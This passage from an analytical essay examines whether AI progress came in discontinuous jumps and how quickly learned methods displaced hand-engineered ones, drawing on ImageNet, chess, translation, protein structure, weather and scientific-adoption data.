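|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Designed features | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Designed features | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Neural networks | 11.7% | 29% |
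| 2014 | Neural network | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | Neural network | 3.57% | 47% |

The error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and by 9.4 points the next year. At the earlier rate, a 9.4-point drop would have taken 3.9 years, so the result was about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also measures the jump on two other scales, because cutting the error from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The jump is four years using the logarithm of the error and six years using its reciprocal.

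All three figures depend on a single earlier interval. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points, and ImageNet has only two. AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the earlier curve is "entirely ambiguous". The organisers also changed some object categories before the 2011 contest and again before 2012. If the real improvement in the first year was 0.8 points instead of 2.4, AlexNet's jump grows from three years to almost eleven.

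Another way to estimate the old trend is to use the second-placed team of 2012, which used designed features and had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Without AlexNet, the winning error would have fallen from 28.2% to 26.2% in two years, or one point a year. AlexNet's error was 9.8 points lower still, which is nearly ten years of progress measured by the raw error, 13 by its logarithm and 17 by its reciprocal. AI Impacts applied its own rules correctly, but this equally reasonable baseline reverses its conclusion on two of the three scales. The record is too short to settle whether AlexNet was a ten-year jump.

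In the PASCAL VOC contest, a related test that had been running for longer, programs had to find the objects in a photograph and draw a box around each one. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, describe progress from 2010 to 2012 as slow, with small gains from combining existing systems. They used a network of AlexNet's design to examine about 2,000 candidate regions in each picture, and raised the best score from 40.4 to 53.7 out of 100. An older system that chose its regions in the same way scored 35.1, so the learned features account for most of the difference between those two systems. If the records were one year apart, the 13.3-point gain would be a ten-year jump as long as earlier gains had averaged less than about 1.2 points a year. That is plausible, though Girshick and colleagues had given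 the network an extra advantage by first training it on ImageNet's photographs.

ImageNet errors kept falling quickly after 2012, and they fell by a larger proportion in 2014 and 2015 than in 2012, the year of AlexNet. The organisers call 2012 "a turning point" in their text and describe a "steady reduction of error every year" beneath their chart. Both descriptions are consistent with a steady decline whose rate changed in 2012.

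Researchers can test whether a trend changed slope. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how efficiently AI models choose research experiments, fits one straight line to the whole record, then fits two separate lines, trying every break date that leaves at least three models on each side. It runs the same search on 3,000 simulated records with no real break to see how often chance alone improves the fit as much. By this test, the trend in efficiency changed in December 2025. The test cannot work for AlexNet because only two contests came before it.

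### Chess ratings from 1984 to 2018

Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the top rating between 1984 and 2018 that equaled ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years.

The top rating for chess programs rose from 1631 in 1984 to 2935 in 2007, about 57 points a year, and then reached 3238 in 2008. At the earlier rate, that last gain of 303 points would have taken 5.3 years instead of one, so it put the rating 4.3 years ahead of the trend. But the association that compiles the ratings had started using a much faster computer at about the time that a strong new program, Rybka 3, joined the list. AI Impacts quotes an estimate that the average program gained 120 points then.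 Without those points, the 2008 rating is little more than two years ahead of the trend.

This smooth curve is weak evidence about how abrupt the switch to learned methods was, because the programs at the top of the list up to 2018 all used hand-written evaluation. The association could not test AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released, and Stockfish adopted its network two years after AI Impacts' data end. Stockfish's change was one of the clearest replacements of hand-written knowledge in AI, but the association's top rating rose by only 44 points that year, from 3529 to 3573, which is less than a year of progress at the long-run rate.

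### How common are large jumps?

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises AI Impacts' search for abrupt progress in 37 technological trends, including building heights and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, produced robust jumps of more than a century's progress in at least one trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) counts 38 trends and reports such a jump in 32% of them.

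That percentage is too high to use as a base rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It treats the figure as a loose upper bound. The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* starts from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list that was not compiled with jumps in mind. Its author judged that 12 of them had made a big jump and guessed that about four (8%) would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. These are one person's quick judgments, but the list is less biased toward jumps than AI Impacts' sample.

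AI Impacts found an average of about one large robust jump per thousand years of each trend. Its two AI records, for chess and image recognition, cover a combined 36 years or so, so at that rate there was only about a 4% chance of finding a jump in them. AI Impacts found none, which is therefore almost no evidence that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies.

Smaller bursts are common in AI. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) used a clustering program to sort 1,079 curves of record scores in vision and language by shape. The program classed 460 as growing continuously, 378 as soon levelling off, and 241 (22%) as staying nearly flat and then rising sharply. Their example of continuous growth is ImageNet. However, most of these benchmarks appeared after 2012, so many of the bursts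 probably came from one neural network overtaking another.

### The same progress on three scales

Suppose a program's odds of answering correctly triple every year. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the *log-odds* are their natural logarithm.

| Year | Correct | Errors | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 98.8% | −4.4 |
| 2 | 3.6% | 96.4% | −3.3 |
| 3 | 10% | 90% | −2.2 |
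| 4 | 25% | 75% | −1.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 6 | 75% | 25% | 1.1 |
| 7 | 90% | 10% | 2.2 |
| 8 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 3.3 |
| 9 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 4.4 |

On a chart of percent correct, the program barely improves at first, climbs from 10% to 90% in four years, and then levels off. In year 4, it jumps 2.4 years ahead of a straight line through the first three years. A chart of errors shows the same curve upside down. But people often think of errors in proportion, and by that measure progress keeps speeding up, with errors falling by 17% between years 3 and 4 and by two-thirds between years 8 and 9. On a chart of log-odds, progress is a straight line with no jumps.

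The best scale depends on the question. Log-odds are useful for extrapolating, and on that scale AlexNet's jump equaled 3.7 years of progress. But if a company can only sell a program once it is 95% accurate, and the program passes that threshold between years 7 and 8, the company gains a product within a year, even if accuracy has improved steadily in log-odds.

Marking a long answer as either right or wrong makes a curve even steeper. Suppose a program adds two numbers whose sum has ten digits. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer is right only 11% of the time. At 95% per digit, that rises to 60%.

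Some sudden improvements can't be explained by scoring alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), language models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, although their overall performance was improving steadily. Researchers disagree about how predictable such leaps are.

How abrupt a change looks depends as much on the assumed trend as on the scale. The Great Eastern, an enormous nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, in which growth accelerates towards a fixed date.

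The same problem affects current AI. The research organisation METR fits an exponential curve to the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, which predicts an ever faster rise. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to the same history, one for the underlying models and one for their reasoning, and predicts that progress will soon level off unless there is another breakthrough.

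### Contests, champions and budgets

A contest held every two years makes steady improvement look abrupt, because two years of work appear at once. AI Impacts' measure corrects for this by calculating how long a gain would have taken at the previous rate, then subtracting the time between records. The protein contest's top score rose from 65.7 points to about 85 in 2020, after rising 12.8 points over the previous two years. At that earlier rate the gain would have taken about three years, so it counts as a jump of only one year.

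Very sparse data can create jumps that the correction doesn't remove. AI Impacts found several in the number of books produced per century, including one after the invention of the printing press. Grace gives them little weight because, in a noisy series with one point per century, a point will sometimes be a hundred years off the trend by chance.

Beating a champion is also a poor guide to the speed of progress, because the public remembers one win from years of gradual improvement. A chess program that gains 57 Elo points a year needs six years to raise its expected score against a champion from 27% to 73%.

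Thresholds can also produce real jumps. Early aeroplanes got faster year by year, but they could not hold the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first nonstop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner.

In image recognition, too, AlexNet's first appearance in 2012 may look more abrupt than the progress behind it. When a learned method overtakes an engineered one, the best recorded result should start improving faster but not jump, provided someone enters the learned method while the two are still about level. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep network in the 2010 or 2011 ImageNet contests, so the record is missing any progress such networks were making before 2012.

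A sudden rise in spending can also put a technology ahead of its trend. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. One commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* also attributes AlphaGo's lead to spending, and argues that forecasters should separate jumps caused by spending from technical breakthroughs because they can watch budgets. Another replies that several of the historical jumps AI Impacts identified also came from spending. The distinction may not matter much to people affected by the result. AlexNet is a clearer case of a technical advance, since its training took less than a week on two graphics cards.

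The first commenter also calculated how far ahead a secret trillion-dollar AI project would have been at a time when the largest projects cost about $100 million. Despite spending 10,000 times as much, it would have been slightly less than four years ahead, because AI compute was already growing so fast. A weakness of measuring jumps in years is that even an enormous jump equals only a few years of progress in a fast-moving field.

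### Do researchers smooth the curve themselves?

The post *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* argues that progress on benchmarks looks smooth partly because researchers stop improving a system once it beats the record. Its example is batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range during training. According to the post, this was a large advance, and removing it would badly hurt later networks even after retuning. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the best ImageNet error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. If researchers had less reason to publish as soon as they were ahead, the same advances might appear as fewer, larger steps.

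One example cannot show how often this happens. The incentive should also be weaker in a contest where teams do not know their rivals' scores, because a team with a good idea then has reason to improve it as much as the deadline allows. The post itself mentions an exception, the 2015 winner ResNet, which nearly halved the error.

A commenter replies that publishing small gains adds points to the curve but does not rule out a jump. Another expects jumps mainly early in a technology's development, when a few key inventions make it work at all, and smaller steps once it matures. On that view, smooth progress on a mature benchmark is a poor guide to what happens when a new kind of method arrives.

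### The idea, the score and the use

AlexNet's central idea developed slowly. Girshick and colleagues trace it to Fukushima's neocognitron, an early network that recognised patterns wherever they appeared in a picture, and to LeCun's work on training such networks. Researchers used these networks heavily in the 1990s, then largely abandoned them for other methods. AlexNet made a few changes to LeCun's design and trained on far more pictures.

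The score changed much faster, dropping 9.4 points in one year. Entrants adopted deep networks almost as quickly. AlexNet was the only deep network entered in 2012, but the vast majority of entries used one in 2013, and almost all did in 2014.

In speech recognition, end-to-end systems took years to match the accuracy of hybrid systems, and many companies kept using hybrids even after that. Learned weather models beat the best physics-based forecast on most measures within a year of becoming competitive, but the main forecasting centres still run both kinds.

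How sudden a change seems also depends on how closely people follow the field. One commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* objects that a smooth graph means little if only a few specialists were following it, and would rather ask whether the effects surprised other decision-makers. Even specialists were unsure how far AlexNet's result would generalize. At the 2012 ImageNet workshop, they argued over whether it would carry over to finding objects in the PASCAL VOC photographs, and Girshick and colleagues did not publish their answer until the following year.

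## How long did the older methods hold out, and what set the date?

The older methods held out for about twenty years or more in nearly every field after the first small neural networks appeared, but mostly for only one to four years after the first deep networks. How long they lasted depends more on which starting point is used than on the field. No single cause explains when they were replaced.

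### Eight changeovers side by side

The table lists the fields by date of benchmark crossover, which is when a system with a neural network in the deciding role first beat the best older system, even if other parts were still engineered. Removal is when the leading systems dropped their main engineered parts (in chess, only the evaluation function). The dates for speech and tabular data are the roughest.

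| Field | First learned attempt | First deep network | Benchmark crossover | Deployment crossover | Removal | Hybrid stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Early 1990s | 2009 | About 2011 | About 2012 | About 2020 | From about 2010 |
| Image recognition | 1989 | 2010 | October 2012 | May 2013 | 2013 | Only for locating objects |
| Go | 1990s | 2014 | March 2016 | About 2018 | October 2017 | AlphaGo, 2016 |
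| Machine translation | 1991 | 2013 | 2016 | Late 2016 | August 2017 | 2006–2015 |
| Chess | 1995 | 2015 | December 2017 | September 2020 | February 2024 | After the crossover, from August 2020 |
| Protein structure | 1990s | About 2015 | 2018 | 2021–22 | 2020 | 2016–2018 |
| Weather | 2018 | 2018 | December 2022 | 2025, alongside physics-based forecasts | Not yet | Current |
| Tabular data | 1990s | 2010s | 2025 | Not yet clear | Not yet | None clear |

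In Go and protein structure prediction, DeepMind had built a fully learned system before most people could use even the hybrid of learned and engineered methods.

In image recognition, LeCun trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits in 1989. By the mid-1990s banks were using such networks, which at one point read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The networks did badly on larger, more complicated pictures, and many researchers moved on. In 2010 Cireşan and colleagues trained a much bigger network on a graphics processor, and it misread only 35 of 10,000 test digits, according to cybertronai's *mnist-deep-mlp*. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in October 2012. In May 2013 Google launched a photo search built on similar networks, which had twice the average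 precision of the other approaches Google had tried (Rosenberg 2013, *Improving Photo Search*). The winner of the 2013 contest in classifying photographs used only neural networks.

In machine translation, rules written by linguists dominated until the end of the 1980s, and phrase-based systems were the standard from soon after 2003 until at least 2015, according to *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020). Researchers had proposed neural translators in 1991 and 1997. The 1997 designs were quite similar to modern ones, but researchers lacked the computing power to pursue the early proposals seriously, according to *Neural Network Models*, an online survey of the field. Complete neural systems reappeared in 2013 and 2014, and one was competitive in 2015 at WMT, the field's main annual contest. A year later, human judges found neural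 systems significantly better than phrase-based ones in eight of the nine language directions where teams entered them (*Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017)). Google switched to a neural system late in 2016, and Facebook completed its switch in August 2017, according to Meyer (2017) in *AI Techniques Now Power All Facebook Translations*.

### How long is a holdout?

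| Field | Years from first learned attempt to crossover | Years from first deep network to crossover | Years from crossover to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | About 20 | 2 | About 9 |
| Image recognition | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| Go | About 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Machine translation | 25 | 3 | 1 |
| Chess | 22 | 2 | 6 |
| Protein structure | 20 or more | 3 | 2 |
| Weather | 4 | 4 | 4 so far |
| Tabular data | 25 or more | Roughly 10 | 1 so far |

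Some early attempts were at easier tasks. The first protein networks predicted local features of a chain, such as whether a stretch formed a coil, but not the chain's overall shape. If we count only attempts at the full task, the older methods for proteins held out for about three years rather than more than twenty. By the same standard, the older methods for ImageNet did not hold out at all, because AlexNet was the first deep network entered. For tabular data, the holdout falls to two years if we count from TabPFN, the first network pretrained on synthetic tables.

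The replacement periods also depend on definitions, though less strongly. Replacement in chess took six years counting from AlphaZero, or three and a half counting from Stockfish's own tests of its network. In speech, it took more than nine years if commercial services count as leading systems, since many of them still used hybrids in 2021.

The first two columns, read separately, show little sign that learned methods are winning faster. In the first, weather is the only short holdout, and one case cannot establish a trend. In the second, the two most recent crossovers had the longest holdouts. Mixing the columns exaggerates the trend, because it compares chess and image recognition, which held out for more than twenty years, with protein structure, weather and tabular data, which held out for between two and four.

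The eight cases are also not independent. In most of these fields, the change depended on the same event, when deep networks became practical to train around 2009 to 2012. A field that started in 1990 was therefore about twenty years too early, while one that started in 2018 could use them immediately. The table also includes recent starters only if their holdouts were short. If a learned method first competed with an incumbent in 2018 and needs thirty years to beat it, the result can't be listed until 2048. Route planning and RNA structure are missing because their older methods are still holding out.

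### Hybrids came first in five of the eight

Speech, Go, translation and protein structure all went through a hybrid stage before a mostly learned system took over, and weather forecasting is still in one. The hybrid stage in translation lasted about nine years. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) describes how researchers first used networks to re-rank a phrase-based system's candidate translations, and later to score its pairs of phrases, while leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

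Neural networks improved in steps inside the older translation systems, and then researchers discarded those systems within about two years. Koehn (2025), in *20 Years of WMT*, describes "a gradual evolution" of the networks, starting with simple neural language models that contest entrants used from 2011. Stahlberg calls the later switch to single-network translation a "radical and sudden departure" from earlier research.

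In chess the order was reversed, with AlphaZero coming before the Stockfish hybrid. In image recognition, the contest winners before AlexNet were already loosely hybrids, since they trained a classifier on hand-designed features. A hybrid more like those in translation appeared only after AlexNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* describes the system that won the 2013 contest for locating objects, which found candidates with hand-designed colour descriptors and then used a network to rescore them. Tabular data had no clear hybrid stage.

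### Hardware built for video games

If an input was available for years before a changeover, it cannot have been enough on its own. It may still have been necessary, but finding a changeover that happened without it would show that it was not.

The lack of cheap parallel hardware is the best explanation of why so little happened before about 2009. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, says an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Backpropagation, which calculates how to change each weight in a network to reduce its error, dates from the 1960s, and LeCun combined it with convolutional networks in 1989. Hooker blames much of the delay after that on ordinary processors, which handle instructions largely one after another and are limited by how fast they can fetch data from memory. Training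 a network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and a graphics processor (GPU) can do many of those multiplications at once because games need the same kind of arithmetic.

Hooker's argument is narrower than Sutton's, because it depends less on the total amount of computing power than on whether the chips suit the method. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs. Research money in the 1980s bought specialised parallel machines, but Hooker says that most of them were built for logic programming and suited neural networks badly.

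GPUs were around for years before most of the crossovers, though. Researchers were training networks on them by the mid-2000s, and in 2006 their main manufacturer, Nvidia, announced CUDA, a platform for using them outside graphics. The winners of the 2011 ImageNet contest for locating objects trained their classifier on a GPU, but they gave it hand-designed features. After AlexNet, every field could see what GPUs made possible, but the crossover still took four years in translation, six in protein structure, ten in weather and about thirteen for tabular data.

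Some neural networks succeeded without GPUs. Banks were using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s, and Stockfish's network runs on ordinary processors. Stockfish still fits a broader version of Hooker's argument, because Nasu designed the network around instructions that those processors execute quickly. Hooker concedes that the argument is hard to test, since nobody can rerun history with different chips.

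### Datasets, and a statistic that needs care

Alexander Wissner-Gross offered a rival explanation in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*. He argued from six cases that advances in AI come soon after the right dataset appears, but long after the right algorithm does.

| Advance | Years since the algorithm | Years since the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
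| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises images, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The averages are correct, but much of the gap comes from how Wissner-Gross dates the inputs. He dates each dataset by the particular collection used but each algorithm by a distant ancestor, so GoogLeNet counts as a variant of a 25-year-old idea although its own design was new in 2014. If he dated both by the version used, GoogLeNet's algorithm would be newer than its dataset.

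Two of the datasets, ImageNet and the Atari games, were also the tests. No system could set a record on ImageNet before it existed, and the Atari "dataset" was a set of games in which the program generated its own experience by playing. Wissner-Gross treats a database of 700,000 grandmaster games as the key dataset for Deep Blue, but the machine relied mainly on search and hand-written evaluation.

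Image recognition is still a strong case for the importance of data. ImageNet's creators calculated that students would need more than 18 years to choose and label the pictures, according to Understanding AI. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, cut that to two years. AlexNet had a thousand times as many weights as a network LeCun described in 1998. Understanding AI argues that LeCun could not have trained anything so large in the early 1990s, even with a big enough supercomputer, because he didn't have enough images. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) argues that the images would have been useless earlier without the computing power, and both arguments are probably right.

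Elsewhere the data was often available before learned methods took over, as with the public archive of protein structures. In translation, the full collection that Koehn and Knowles used dated from the 2013 contest and held about 25 times as much text as their network needed to overtake the phrase-based system. The field therefore had enough data three years before neural systems won. This comparison overstates what the older networks could have done with that data, because Koehn and Knowles used a later, improved design. The phrase-based systems also had plenty of data. A language model at the 2014 contest had been trained on 976 billion words and word fragments of English.

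Weather forecasting fits Wissner-Gross's pattern better. ECMWF released the main part of its ERA5 reanalysis in 2019, three years before the crossover, although cruder reanalyses had existed since the 1990s. The explanation hardly applies to AlphaZero or TabPFN, whose developers generated their training data by computer.

### Better training, and someone willing to try it

Improved training techniques are the hardest explanation to test, because almost every winning system contains one. Translation offers some direct evidence. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) reports that a few additions raised its networks' scores by 4.3 to 11.2 BLEU points over their own baselines. One addition was back-translation, in which a program translates ordinary text in the target language back into the source language to create extra training pairs. Even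 the smallest gain exceeds the 2.7 points by which Koehn and Knowles's network beat a phrase-based system trained on the same data. The languages and tests differed, but without such techniques networks would probably have overtaken phrase-based systems later.

Which techniques mattered depends on the level of performance in question. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of what researchers had to add to 2011 best practice to reach 95% accuracy on ImageNet. The essential additions were batch normalisation and two related ways of letting signals skip layers. All three became standard after AlexNet, so they cannot explain the 2012 crossover. AlexNet did use a new technique called dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it cannot rely too heavily on any of them.

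Leech and colleagues also blame mistaken beliefs. Many researchers thought that networks with several layers were too unstable to train, and that large networks would inevitably memorise their examples instead of learning anything general. Such beliefs can delay a changeover even when everything else needed is available, because nobody runs the experiment, as happened in the first two ImageNet contests. In weather forecasting, GPUs and suitable network designs had existed for several years when ECMWF began exploring learned models in 2018.

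### Concentrated spending

Large budgets clearly mattered in Go and chess, where DeepMind used thousands of specialised chips, and possibly in protein structure. They had little to do with learned methods overtaking engineered ones in image recognition and translation. AlexNet was trained on two consumer graphics cards. At the 2016 WMT translation contest, the University of Edinburgh's group won or tied for first in seven of the eight language directions it entered, among teams restricted to the contest's own training data. The next year it tied for first in 11 of 12, and *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017) notes that even its deeper models were each trained on a single GPU.

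Leech and colleagues date the big influx of capital to about 2016 and attribute it to the earlier success in image recognition, so in that field the money came after the crossover. The billions of dollars spent earlier on developing GPUs were a less direct investment, meant to improve graphics.

Spending also has a limited effect on the date, because compute has grown so fast since 2010 that even an enormous budget puts a laboratory only a few years ahead. That could explain much of DeepMind's lead in Go, but not why an older method would hold out for twenty years. Running costs matter more in deployment. Facebook's *Transitioning entirely to neural machine translation* says that the computing needed for its 2,000 translation directions at first looked prohibitively expensive, until engineers made the software 2.5 times as efficient.

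### The last ingredient to arrive

Hooker argues that a breakthrough needs several ingredients and fails if any one is missing. If so, the last ingredient to arrive sets the date of a crossover, and that ingredient seems to have varied by field. Image recognition lacked programmable GPUs and a large labelled dataset until 2006–2009. Stockfish needed a network fast enough for its search, and tabular prediction needed the idea of pretraining on synthetic tables. In protein structure the last ingredient was probably a better network design, and in weather it may have been serious interest from forecasters. With only eight cases and five candidate causes, other pairings of case and cause would fit the dates about as well.

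## How quickly did researchers and users switch?

Entrants in the ImageNet contest switched to deep networks within about a year of AlexNet's win. Scientists in other fields have moved much more slowly. In 2024, after nearly a decade of rapid growth in AI use, only about one paper in ten in the physical sciences and engineering used AI methods. Large organisations typically started using learned methods about two years after those methods overtook engineered ones on benchmarks, though some of their competitors kept the older methods far longer.

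### The substitution curve

In 1971 Fisher and Pry proposed a formula for how one technology takes over from another, as margarine did from butter. If f is the new method's share of all use, then

f / (1 − f) = exp(k(t − t₀))

The left side is the odds, the new method's share divided by the old method's share. Time t is in years, t₀ is the date when the two methods have equal shares, and k sets the speed. The formula follows from assuming that the new method gains share at a rate of k × f × (1 − f). Gains are small at first because few people use the new method and can show it to others, and at the end because few users of the old method remain.

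The odds grow by the same factor every year, so two measurements determine the curve. If a learned method's share rises from 20% to 50% in two years, its odds rise from 0.25 to 1. The odds therefore double every year, and k is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

| Year | Odds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 8 | 89% |

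Forecasters usually express the speed as the time from a 10% share to a 90% share. Over that period the odds rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, which takes ln 81 / k = 4.39/k years, or 6.3 years in the example.

Fisher and Pry assumed that the new method eventually replaces the old one completely and that k is constant. Easingwood, Mahajan and Muller (1981), in *A nonsymmetric responding logistic model for forecasting technological substitution*, dropped the second assumption. Their curve lets the influence of earlier adopters change over time, so the second half of a changeover can take longer than the first. That seems realistic where the users with the least to lose switch early.

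### How fast AI researchers switched

If the share of ImageNet entries using deep networks rose from roughly 10% in 2012 to 90% in 2013, the switch took one year. Contest entrants can switch more easily than almost anyone, because they compete on a single score and have no customers who depend on last year's program.

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) estimates how often AI researchers published on each machine-learning technique from 1993 to 2018. Publications on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while those on other techniques stayed roughly level and so made up a shrinking share of a growing field. The older techniques lost share mainly because newcomers and new work went elsewhere.

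*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) analyzes the terms used in abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2000 and 2018. It gives a term more weight the more often a paper uses it, and less if a great many papers use it. "Convolutional neural network" and "recurrent neural network" had almost no weight before 2012 and a lot afterwards, while Bayesian methods, feature selection and support vector machines (a popular kind of classifier) lost weight. Because the analysis compares two long periods, it confirms the direction of the change but can't show how fast it happened. Most of the techniques that lost weight were also learned methods, so the analysis mainly shows one kind of learning replacing another.

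Researchers with less money switched later. At AAAI, another large AI conference, universities ranked 301st to 500th in the world still gave more weight to the older techniques between 2012 and 2018 than large technology firms did. Ahmed and Wahed attribute this partly to unequal access to computing power. They also used other branches of computer science as a comparison to estimate how many extra papers the large firms published because of deep learning. The effect was small until 2014, while few people trained networks on graphics processors, and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019.

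Measured by citations, the switch came much earlier. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) compared citations to 106,278 publications on neural networks with citations to 65,522 on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as written rules and logic. Symbolic AI was cited more from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s. Neural networks were clearly ahead from the mid-1990s, well over a decade before AlexNet.

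The dates differ because they come from comparisons with different rivals. Neural networks had passed symbolic AI in citations by the mid-1990s, but within machine learning they were then losing ground to support vector machines and Bayesian models, which Cardon and colleagues left out of their comparison. Citations also depend partly on funding. Between 1964 and 1974, a small circle of symbolic researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research money from the US Air Force and the military research agency ARPA, so their lead in citations in those years is weak evidence that their methods worked better.

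### Did benchmarks speed up the switch?

Koch and Peterson argue that AI researchers could converge on deep learning so quickly because they had already agreed to judge methods by benchmark scores. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at ARPA's successor DARPA, proposed awarding speech-recognition money by competition. Teams would run their programs on recordings they had not seen, the most accurate would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. Linguists had dismissed statistical systems as "dumb engineering", and years of debate had not settled the matter. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon, and the next year it won decisively against a larger field.

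Benchmarks later shaped careers too. Once the main conferences expected record scores, the safest way to get a paper accepted was to slightly improve the record-holding method, which after 2012 was usually a deep network. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes benchmarks and deep networks as reinforcing each other, since deep networks are hard to explain and therefore harder to judge by anything except their scores. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around deep learning and thinks its acceptance might have taken many more years without benchmarks such as ImageNet.

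This is a good explanation of why researchers switched quickly once a learned method had won, but a poor one of when it won. AI researchers had been running benchmark contests for 25 years before AlexNet, and for most of that time several kinds of method stayed competitive. The protein contest ran for more than twenty years before a learned method took the lead. In 2017, social scientists held their own prediction contest, the Fragile Families competition, and machine learning couldn't make up for the sparse data. Koch and Peterson also rely on interviews and the history of one field, and they don't compare it with a similar field that lacked benchmarks, so they can't say how many years benchmarks saved.

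### Decades, not years, in the other sciences

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) provides the best measurement of the wider spread. It used a language model to find the sentences about methods in the abstracts of 227 million works published between 1960 and 2024, and to classify whether any of those methods were AI. People checked a sample of 911 abstracts and found that about 83% of those labelled as using AI did use it, and that the model had identified 96% of the abstracts that used AI.

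| Domain | Share of works using AI methods, 2024 | A leading field |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | Computer science, 23.5% |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | Neuroscience, 10% |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | Cardiology, 5.4% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | Business and management, 5.7% |

The percentages exclude works that report no method. In the physical sciences and engineering, the share was about 1% in the 1990s and began rising rapidly around 2015. The rise began about a year later in the other domains.

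Castro-Torres and colleagues give shares for two periods in the journal PLOS ONE, from both the abstracts and the full text of the same articles. If the typical articles in the two periods appeared eight years apart, these shares allow a rough fit of the substitution curve. In the abstracts, the odds rose from 0.011 to 0.048, so k is about 0.18.

| Text examined | Up to 2019 | 2020–2024 | Implied time from 10% to 90% |
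|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 1.1% | 4.6% | 24 years |
| Full text | 5.6% | 12.4% | 40 years |

The two estimates come from the same articles, so the gap between them is a reason to be cautious about all such counts. Part of the growth in abstracts apparently came from authors becoming more willing to mention AI there. Both estimates also assume that every article will eventually use AI. If the share levels off at 30% instead, the full-text data imply that it would take 31 years to go from 10% to 90% of that ceiling. Growth also sped up around 2015, so using a single value of k for the whole period probably understates how fast the switch is now.

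Most of these scientists were replacing simpler statistical methods rather than hand-written rules. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) covers 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025, found by searching for 255 technique names. In the health and social sciences, deep learning began to displace these simpler methods between 2015 and 2021, and commercial language models brought a further wave after 2022. The displaced methods include logistic regression, which is also fitted to data but lets a researcher see how much each factor matters. That gives some scientists a reason to keep it even though it is less accurate. *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (2026) reports that the number of natural science papers using deep learning has risen every year since 2012, but papers without it still outnumber them.

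### What publication counts leave out

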